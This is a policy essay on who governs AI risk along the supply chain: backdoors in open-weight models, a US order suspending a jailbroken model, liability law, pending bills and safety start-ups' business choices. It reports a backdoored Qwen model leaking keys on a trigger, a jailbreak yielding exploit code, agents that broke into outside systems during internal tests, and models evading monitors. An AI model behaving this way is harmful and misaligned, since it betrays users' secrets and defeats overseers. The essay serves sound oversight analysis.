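Deployers are advised to check the file before testing the model because hidden faults are hard to find by testing. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. When the altered model ran inside a coding agent and encountered a particular trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. A company that didn't know the trigger could test the model for a long time without seeing the leak.

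A signature can show that nobody altered a file after its developer signed it, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. Researchers at F5 Labs note that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data, so a buyer can't easily check for deliberate faults.

Some of the work is becoming easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools on GitHub for finding weaknesses in a model and measuring whether a fix has worked. A related public index tests models with legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, which matters because a model that refused everything would look very safe but be useless.

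Microsoft and NVIDIA both signed the July letter against restricting open weights, so they have an interest in presenting the risks as manageable. The measures are still sensible, and most would also suit a company using a hosted model. It is less clear whether companies will adopt them, because the guidance is voluntary and the flagged models on GitHub show how easily people overlook free security advice.

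### Deployers who won't act and deployers who can't

Legal liability gives some companies a reason to reduce risk. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that a business running an open-weight model itself may have no provider that has agreed to cover its losses if the model's answers are harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. This should make the business more careful, at least about harms that a customer would notice and trace back to it. It has much less reason to worry about harm to strangers or problems it can leave to the developer.

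A criminal gang that runs its own model is also a deployer, and arguments about liability won't persuade it to install safeguards. It can still gain the extra capability described above by adding tools and organising agents into teams.

Other deployers are willing but lack the skill, a problem Reed and colleagues raised. How much this matters depends on the measure. Any small software company could appoint one agent as safety lead, which takes a few lines of instructions, but finding a backdoor takes specialists, and even they might fail. A small clinic that buys a finished agent may not be able to edit its instructions or read its logs. It can still decide whether to buy the agent and what work to give it, but the company that built the agent has to take most of the other measures.

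## Which companies governments can reach

Among those trying to reduce AI risk, only governments can force a careless company to act. For this to work, a government must find the company, make it comply, and give an order that reduces the risk. Any of these steps can fail, and which one does depends on where in the supply chain the government intervenes.

| Point in the chain | Can a government find it? | Can a government compel it? | Would an order reduce the risk? |
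|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers and data centres | Mostly, apart from smugglers | Yes, if it has power over the seller | It slows future models but not finished ones |
| Developer of a hosted model | Yes | Yes, if the company is based there | Yes, for everyone who uses the model |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, if the company is based there | Mainly before the weights are public |
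| Cloud host | Yes | Yes, where it operates | Partly, because users can move |
| Integrators and deployers | Yes, but there are many thousands | Yes, but checking them all is expensive | Yes, for accidents in their own products |
| Criminal with a private copy | Rarely | Only once caught | Usually too late |

### How the US government switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without an export licence, even inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). According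 to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

The letter didn't explain the security concern, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

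The order didn't cover any of those other models, so if Anthropic is right, it took away little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the government acted by private letter. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

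The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos for a group of American organisations, which included over 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the order, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

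By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also flags harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

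It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easy the technique is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might therefore have prevented the shutdown, or at least forced the government to explain why it disagreed.

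The government found the company and made it comply in one evening, for a product with hundreds of millions of users. No regulator could make thousands of hospitals comply that fast. But the order was very blunt. Everyone lost access to the model, including Mythos partners, who were using it to find and fix software flaws.

### Doubts about the order

It isn't clear that the government had the legal power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted nearly all foreigners. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable's users send prompts and get answers without ever seeing the weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside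 these rules. It could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but under its own rules, potential access alone isn't a release.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed at once. It had offices, staff and federal contracts to lose, and was preparing to go public. These things make a frontier developer easy to compel, even when the law is doubtful.

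Observers also disagreed about the government's motives. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using them. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

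A serious concern with relying on regulators to reduce risk is that officials can use the power to block models for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Why published weights are different

The day after the shutdown, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. If someone had found a dangerous jailbreak in the model a week later, neither Beijing nor Washington could have disabled the copies by sending a letter. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

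In June, the US government restricted the kind of model that its developer could still monitor and correct. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that open-weight models have so far not faced export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The government's risk review of new AI models also leaves out open-weight models, a gap that Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes partly to an industry campaign led by Nvidia.

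The obvious place to intervene is the decision to publish a model's weights, and the Chinese government may soon control that decision. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes draft Chinese rules on exporting advanced AI technology, which are open for public comment until 15 November. Their thresholds include 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten models on certain leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. Under the rules, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs.

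The draft therefore restricts possession and leaves access alone, roughly the reverse of what the US did in June. That makes more sense as a safety measure, since a host can cut off access later, though China may mainly want to keep its technology from competitors. It also means that the Chinese government is best placed to limit the spread of Chinese weights, and most people working on AI risk in America or Europe have little hope of influencing it.

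Shutting down hosted models may also drive customers to models that nobody can shut down. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at the G7 summit in June about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed the world that Washington had a kill switch.

This is plausible, but hard to separate from the effect of price. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says Chinese models win today largely because they are cheap. Still, no future recall will reach customers who move to private copies, so governments have reason to use this power sparingly.

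### Chips

A government that can't compel a foreign developer may be able to compel the developer's suppliers. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some Chinese developers rent time on these chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them.

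A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this rental. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

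If that is right, the rule could affect open-weight models that no American regulator could inspect, and give defenders longer to prepare for each one. It cannot affect Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since 27 July. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, which is unlikely if enforcement is patchy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

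The control may also weaken over time. When DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their own chips the same day, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't mean China can do without American chips yet.

Chip controls would also slow a careful Chinese company, one that tests its models thoroughly and delays releasing their weights, just as much as a company that does neither.

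### Companies that host Chinese models

Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosts are easy to find and have assets that a court can seize. They include large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

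It is much less clear that liability would change the outcome. A host facing large damages for any harm done with a Chinese model would probably stop offering it. Law-abiding customers would then lose a cheap service, while criminals could rent chips to run the model themselves or use a foreign host, probably with less monitoring.

Defining a Chinese model is also difficult. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, or one that an American start-up improves and a European company later hosts. Such cases are common, since about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma adds that a ban on downloads may not be lawful. Every restriction Congress has passed applies to the government's own purchases. One requires DeepSeek's models to be removed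 from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

A better rule would make hosts liable for failing to monitor for misuse, whatever country a model comes from. A host could then keep offering Kimi K3 as long as it watched for misuse and banned the accounts responsible. This is close to the standard Narayanan and Kapoor suggested for hosts. The rule still wouldn't cover models run on private machines, but it wouldn't push more people towards running them there.

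### Laws that divide the duties

Some laws give each company in the chain its own duties. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, who are mostly developers, from providers of AI systems, who are often integrators, and from deployers. Its strictest rules for systems cover uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those rules, so the dates now differ widely:

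| Role under the EU AI Act | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell integrators what they need to know; for the most powerful models, also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
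| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs | The same dates as for the system's provider |

For now, the EU's heaviest duties fall on developers, and a bank that uses AI to approve loans has another year before most of its duties begin. But the Act has banned a few practices, such as social scoring, for both providers and deployers since February 2025.

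The Act also addresses how to find and compel foreign companies. A developer outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it before selling a general-purpose model there. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could work on Fable much as the American letter did, at least within Europe, but not on existing copies of an open-weight model.

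The Act has two relevant gaps. First, most of a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, so a model used only inside the company may not be covered. Second, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that, as Williams and colleagues noted, so the rule will not cover almost any company that weakens a model's safeguards.

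Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027, is narrower. It covers decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Developers must give deployers information about their tools, and deployers must inform the people affected. If a decision is unlawfully discriminatory, the developer and the deployer are each liable for their own share of the fault. An employer's share can depend on whether it used a hiring tool as the developer intended or for a purpose the developer warned against.

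This gives both companies a reason to be careful, and prevents either from shifting all the blame to the other. But it works only if the victim and the decision can be identified and a court can reach both companies. A rejected job applicant's case may meet these conditions, but a case about an attack that someone planned with a private copy of a model probably won't.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

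When more than one company could have prevented a harm, lawyers and economists often recommend holding liable the one that could have done so at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), called that party the cheapest cost avoider. A company that has to pay for the harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

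Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same AI agent, and its dosing errors cause $40 million of harm a year. Each hospital could prevent its own share of the errors by spending $20,000 on extra checks, or the integrator (the company that built the agent) could prevent them all by adding a dose limit for $2 million. Although each hospital would spend less than the integrator, together the hospitals would spend $20 million, ten times the integrator's cost. Liability should therefore fall on the integrator.

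If a hospital uses the agent on a children's ward although the instructions forbid it, the hospital should be liable, because it can easily stop this and the integrator may not know about it. If a model explains how to make a virus more transmissible, the cheapest precaution may be for the developer to filter the training data. If one customer asks a hosted model a hundred suspicious questions, the host is better placed to notice. Stout applies the principle in this way to companies that provide access to models.

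So the principle gives a different answer for each kind of harm. It is also hard to apply, because courts rarely know what each precaution would have cost, and the costs change as the technology does. Preventing some harms takes two companies acting together. For example, a hospital may be able to use an agent safely only if the integrator tells it which patients the tests left out. Making one company pay for all the harm could then leave the other with too little reason to do its part, much like the weak one-sided rules in Laufer and colleagues' model.

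The company that can prevent a harm most cheaply may also be unable to pay for it. A start-up with $1 million in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so a precaution that removed the risk for $100,000 would be worth taking. But the start-up can lose at most its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, and liability gives it no financial reason to spend the $100,000. Even a rich frontier developer couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic. For the largest risks, governments therefore have to check precautions before anything goes wrong, or require companies to buy insurance from insurers that do so.

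### Three bills before Congress

The main proposals in Congress do try to act beforehand, and they do it at the developer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how early they intervene:

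- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow and a minimum level of human oversight over development.

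Requiring approval only before release could have been too late to stop the OpenAI agents that broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, because they were taking part in internal tests. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering such cases, although an evaluator would have to be involved before the company began its own testing.

It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and no chance to set conditions for the test, while OpenAI could have restricted its agents' internet access. OpenAI was probably the company that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

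A government can do little good by refusing to approve an open-weight model after its release, so it would need to require approval beforehand. But an American requirement would work mainly on American developers. A Chinese company that publishes its weights from China has little reason to apply for an American licence, and if it were refused one, Americans could still find copies.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so states could keep regulating deployers, as Colorado does, while the federal government focused on developers. Many companies would dislike having to follow both sets of rules, but the division makes some sense. There are few enough frontier developers for one regulator to know each of them well, and a state may be better placed to hear from people who were turned down for a job or a loan.

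Hashim and colleagues argue that the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is timing, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months, so by then anyone could download a model more capable than today's best closed ones. The commerce secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. During those 18 months, the government's main tool under the Act would therefore be an order much like the one it sent to Anthropic in June, but with a firmer legal basis.

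## Whom a safety company should sell to

A law can require companies to test and monitor their AI, but someone has to make the tests and monitors. Start-ups now sell both, as well as interpretability tools, which help people understand what happens inside a model. Each start-up has to choose its customers, and the choice is largely between developers and deployers.

Marius Hobbhahn has had to make this choice as head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming (when an AI pursues its own goals while appearing to do what people want). In *The case for AGI safety products*, he argues that some tools can both earn a profit and reduce the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as systems that can carry out safety research projects that would take an expert at least six months.

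Hobbhahn thinks safety work can have the most effect at the companies building the most advanced AI. But there are few of them, and he warns that a start-up that needs revenue can be "pulled sideways". It may begin by selling safety tests to developers and find that they pay more for tests of ability, or for practice environments for training their models. Or it may find that developers are too small a market and start making products for ordinary businesses.

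Hobbhahn thinks the move to business products is harmless only if what the start-up learns there transfers to much more capable systems. Otherwise the founders have given up work on the risks they cared about in exchange for sales. He says almost everything depends on this condition, and that anyone who thinks AGI safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs should reject his argument. He also worries about fooling himself, because one can nearly always argue that a profitable decision will help safety in the long run, and sometimes the argument is right.

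### Does the work transfer?

The work has to transfer in two ways. First, tools built for today's AI have to remain useful for later systems. Hobbhahn expects AGI to come from a version of current methods, so he thinks much of the work will last. For example, a monitor can check the code an agent writes even if people can no longer follow the agent's reasoning.

Second, solutions to common problems have to help with rare ones. Thousands of businesses want to stop an agent from leaking private files, while very few companies need to know whether an unreleased model is scheming against its developer. Limits on what an agent can access help with both problems. A good interpretability method could also have many uses. Goodfire examined a medical AI model and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026).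 The result is valuable, but it doesn't show that the method would expose a model that was trying to hide something.

Apollo is a good test case because it has described its plans publicly. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It planned to sell first to companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents, and later to a broader market. Its product, Watcher, checks agents' behaviour for more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code, according to Apollo's *Introducing Watcher for AI oversight*. Security teams can use it to block an action or to investigate a failure afterwards. Watcher now monitors trillions of tokens a month at fast-growing companies and multinationals, according to Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*.

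This may not be the drift that Hobbhahn warned about, because Apollo has kept working with developers. It tested the system that decides which actions Anthropic's coding agents may take, and in September it attacked a similar system at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities, which the two companies are working to fix. Apollo also publishes findings from its monitoring work so that developers can improve their own monitors. At least some of its expertise is therefore useful to both kinds of customer.

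It is much less clear that the work will transfer to more capable AI. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research expects misalignment to become harder to detect as models get better at recognising when someone is checking them, and thinks that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. Monitoring agents at a bank provides plenty of practice at catching careless ones, but very little at catching ones that deliberately hide what they are doing. Hobbhahn considered monitoring the most promising kind of safety product, but acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

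Privacy also limits what a supplier can learn. Hobbhahn argues that companies get real-world data that researchers would struggle to obtain. But customers can run Watcher on their own servers and keep the logs there, which many will want to do because the logs may contain secret code. Apollo then learns only what the customer agrees to share.

Apollo has tried to protect its mission by reserving two board seats for independent directors who can put that mission ahead of other considerations. One joined the three-seat board in January, and the second will join if the board grows to six. This makes it harder for the company to drift from its mission without anyone objecting, but it can't ensure that the work transfers.

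### BlueDot's case for the market

BlueDot Impact is less worried about drift. In its essay on safety start-ups, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue that researchers who live on grants can spend years on the wrong problem as long as they persuade funders that it matters, while a company that depends on revenue soon finds out if nobody wants its product. They think drifting away from the original mission is an improvement if that mission was a poor one.

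They also argue that products reach people whom research doesn't. A hospital manager who has never worried about AI takeover can still buy a monitoring tool. Once such tools are on sale, a government can require hospitals to use them. Start-ups can also raise far more money than charities, since venture capitalists put about $190 billion into AI in 2025.

Mawby and Landes don't accept that if a product is profitable, someone else will build it anyway. Online payments had existed since the 1990s, but Stripe didn't make them easy for programmers to add to a website until 2010. If a start-up makes a useful safety tool available even six months earlier, those six months are part of the start-up's counterfactual effect.

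The main weakness of this case is that customers pay to solve their own problems. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Kat Woods's objection that customers usually care about improving their own lives, not the world. A bank's purchases therefore provide good feedback about accidents at banks but almost none about catastrophic risks. Geoff Ralston, whose fund invests in safety start-ups, including Apollo, acknowledges in *How profits can drive AI safety* that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with some of the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned AI.

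Some readers of both essays objected that good monitors could speed up the adoption of AI, as RLHF did. Hobbhahn replied that monitors probably would make AI more useful to businesses, but were unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full time. That answers only part of the objection, because a commenter also worried that wider use would make developing new models more profitable. One start-up probably adds very little to that effect, but it may not add much to safety either, so the company's small size is not a reason to dismiss the objection.

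Others think safety companies have a poor record of sticking to their purpose. The usual examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both train frontier models. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, one sceptic first wrote that every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies developing general-purpose frontier AI. The narrower claim gives little reason to object to a company that only sells monitors.

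### Three kinds of buyer

Governments buy safety work too. They differ from developers and deployers in ways that affect both a supplier's business and the risks it can reduce:

| | Frontier developers | Deployers and integrators | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A handful | Many thousands | A few agencies |
| Budget | Very large, but they can also build their own tools | Small to large, and large in total | Often modest contracts |
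| Access they can give | Unreleased models and training records, on the developer's terms | Their own agents and logs; weights only if the model is open | Their legal powers, or what developers agree to |
| Supplier's independence | Weak, since each customer matters a great deal | Stronger, until someone buys the supplier | Strong towards developers, weaker towards the government |
| What they ask for | Help with training, evidence about safeguards, tests of ability | Protection from leaks and manipulation, reliable agents, records for auditors | Threat models, private tests, assessments of models |

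A market with few customers can still be worth a lot of money. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for over $5 billion in the summer of 2026, more than four times its valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. However, a developer that can afford to spend $5 billion on a supplier can also build many tools itself, which reduces the difference the supplier makes.

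Developers can also offer access that nobody else can. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI linked the agreements partly to its commitments in an accord with the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers' demand for safety work may therefore depend on political pressure as well as on how useful the work is.

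A safety company that sells to an AI developer may have to give up some control over what it publishes. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

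Critics think this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. It is still more access than outsiders had before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack in the summer spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

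Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to fix problems during training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Such work may reduce risk more than a public report would, but the public shouldn't treat a company that helps OpenAI train its models as a neutral judge of them.

Governments ask for work that few businesses would pay for. In 2025 the EU announced a €9.08 million tender for help assessing general-purpose models, including the risks of biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, under which a group of organisations will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical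 Assistance for AI Safety*, calls for tests private to the Commission. Keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but presumably also prevents the supplier from selling the tests to anyone else.

The sums are small. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts this contract at about €1.8 million, shared among several organisations. One of them, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. It also assesses OpenAI's models before release and has published some of its reports independently of the company. Suppliers can therefore work for governments and developers at the same time.

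A government contract doesn't guarantee access to models, though. Apollo warned in May that governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control unless they can examine models more deeply. A supplier whose only customer is a government could be free to criticise a model but have too little information to do it well.

Selling to only a few customers is difficult in other ways. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs sells mainly to researchers, advises founders in this position to charge more, because customers often have no alternative. Higher prices help make up for having few customers, but they also make the company more dependent on each one. Petersson also explains in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that it is hard to know whether you have made something people want when the problem lies in the future.

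### What happened to Promptfoo

Selling to deployers seems to keep a safety company independent of AI developers, since no single customer matters very much, but Promptfoo shows how quickly that can change. Promptfoo, a start-up founded in 2024, made software that attacks an AI application with hostile prompts and checks whether it leaks data, misuses its tools or breaks its rules. By March 2026 it had 23 staff, more than 350,000 software developers had used its product, and teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US companies relied on it. These figures come from the founders, but they suggest that a very small company can reach many deployers.

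On 9 March, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its tests into Frontier, a platform where businesses create and run AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the software would remain open source and keep working with other developers' models. Promptfoo was still open source and receiving updates in late October, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). OpenAI now directs users of its older testing product to Promptfoo.

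Deployers have therefore kept the tool but lost an independent supplier. A bank that uses Promptfoo to compare GPT with Claude now relies on software owned by GPT's maker. There is no evidence that OpenAI has biased the tests, and anyone can inspect the open-source code or continue an independent version. A more likely problem is that OpenAI decides what Promptfoo's staff build next. It could prioritize Frontier customers or neglect a kind of attack that its own models handle badly, and outsiders would find a missing test much harder to notice than a biased one.

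The purchase could still reduce risk. If the tests become a normal part of building an agent on Frontier, they will reach companies that would never have looked for a testing tool. OpenAI's researchers could also use what Promptfoo knows about failures at deployers to improve the models, which is the kind of connection Hobbhahn and BlueDot both want. Whether this outweighs the loss of independence depends on how well OpenAI keeps supporting people who use other companies' models.

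Other testing start-ups have sold themselves. The security company Zscaler now owns SPLX, and Anaconda, which makes programming tools, owns Enkrypt AI. Neither buyer is a frontier developer, so their conflicts of interest are less direct. Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million from investors, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*, and investors usually want to sell their stake eventually. Founders who want to stay independent should decide how they would respond to an acquisition offer before they raise much money.

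### An example with invented figures

Suppose a start-up has enough staff to build its monitor for either developers or deployers, but not both. For each kind of customer, its founders estimate the four factors that determine leverage and multiply them.

They guess that 60% of the risk passes through developers. A few sales would cover half of that, but the monitor would stop only 10% of the risk it covered, because the remaining failures are hard to catch. Developers would have built most of this protection themselves, so only 20% of the benefit would depend on the start-up. The other 40% of the risk passes through deployers, and the start-up could cover only 2% of it. But the failures there are simpler, so the monitor would stop 30% of those it covered, and 70% of the benefit would not happen without the start-up.

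| Customer | Share of risk | Coverage | Effectiveness | Counterfactual share | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Deployers | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.00168 |
| Deployers, with more sales | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.00672 |
| Developers, as open-weight models spread | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.003 |

Selling to developers removes 0.6% of the total risk, about three and a half times as much as selling to deployers. Selling to deployers would remove more if the start-up could raise its coverage of them from 2% to above about 7%, so the decision depends heavily on whether the founders are good at selling to many customers.

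The last row halves the share of risk that passes through developers, from 60% to 30%, to represent the spread of open-weight models. Deployers then need only about 3.6% coverage to match developers. But if the other 30% moves to honest companies that run open models themselves, deployers handle 70% of the risk, and even 2% coverage removes 0.00294, almost as much as selling to developers. If it moves to criminals with private copies, neither developers nor deployers can reduce it, and selling to deployers still removes only 0.00168.

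By the same figures, Hobbhahn's condition requires a large indirect benefit when coverage is low. Suppose the start-up sells to deployers at 2% coverage, and this also improves monitoring at developers. That improvement would have to be worth 0.00432, or 72% of what direct sales to developers would achieve, for the two strategies to match. At 6% coverage, it would need to be worth only 16%. A company therefore needs a very strong argument for transfer unless it has many business customers.

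Nobody knows the first factor for either kind of customer. The founders can measure how well their monitor catches failures they plant, but not how well it would catch a more capable model that was trying to evade detection. They can ask developers what they already plan to build, though the answer may be incomplete or out of date. Coverage is the easiest factor to estimate, but a count of customers can mislead because a company may use the monitor on one harmless chatbot and leave its riskiest agents unmonitored.

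The shares of risk also don't have to add up to 100%, because one risk may pass through both points. If an attacker steals a bank's login and uses a hosted model to write malware, both the bank and the developer could notice. The founders can't add the two results together, because they might count the same attack twice.

The answer also depends on which harms the founders want to prevent. The 40% of risk assigned to deployers might consist mostly of everyday accidents. If the founders care only about catastrophes, and 5% of catastrophic risk passes through deployers, the start-up would have to cover 57% of that share to match the effect of selling to developers.
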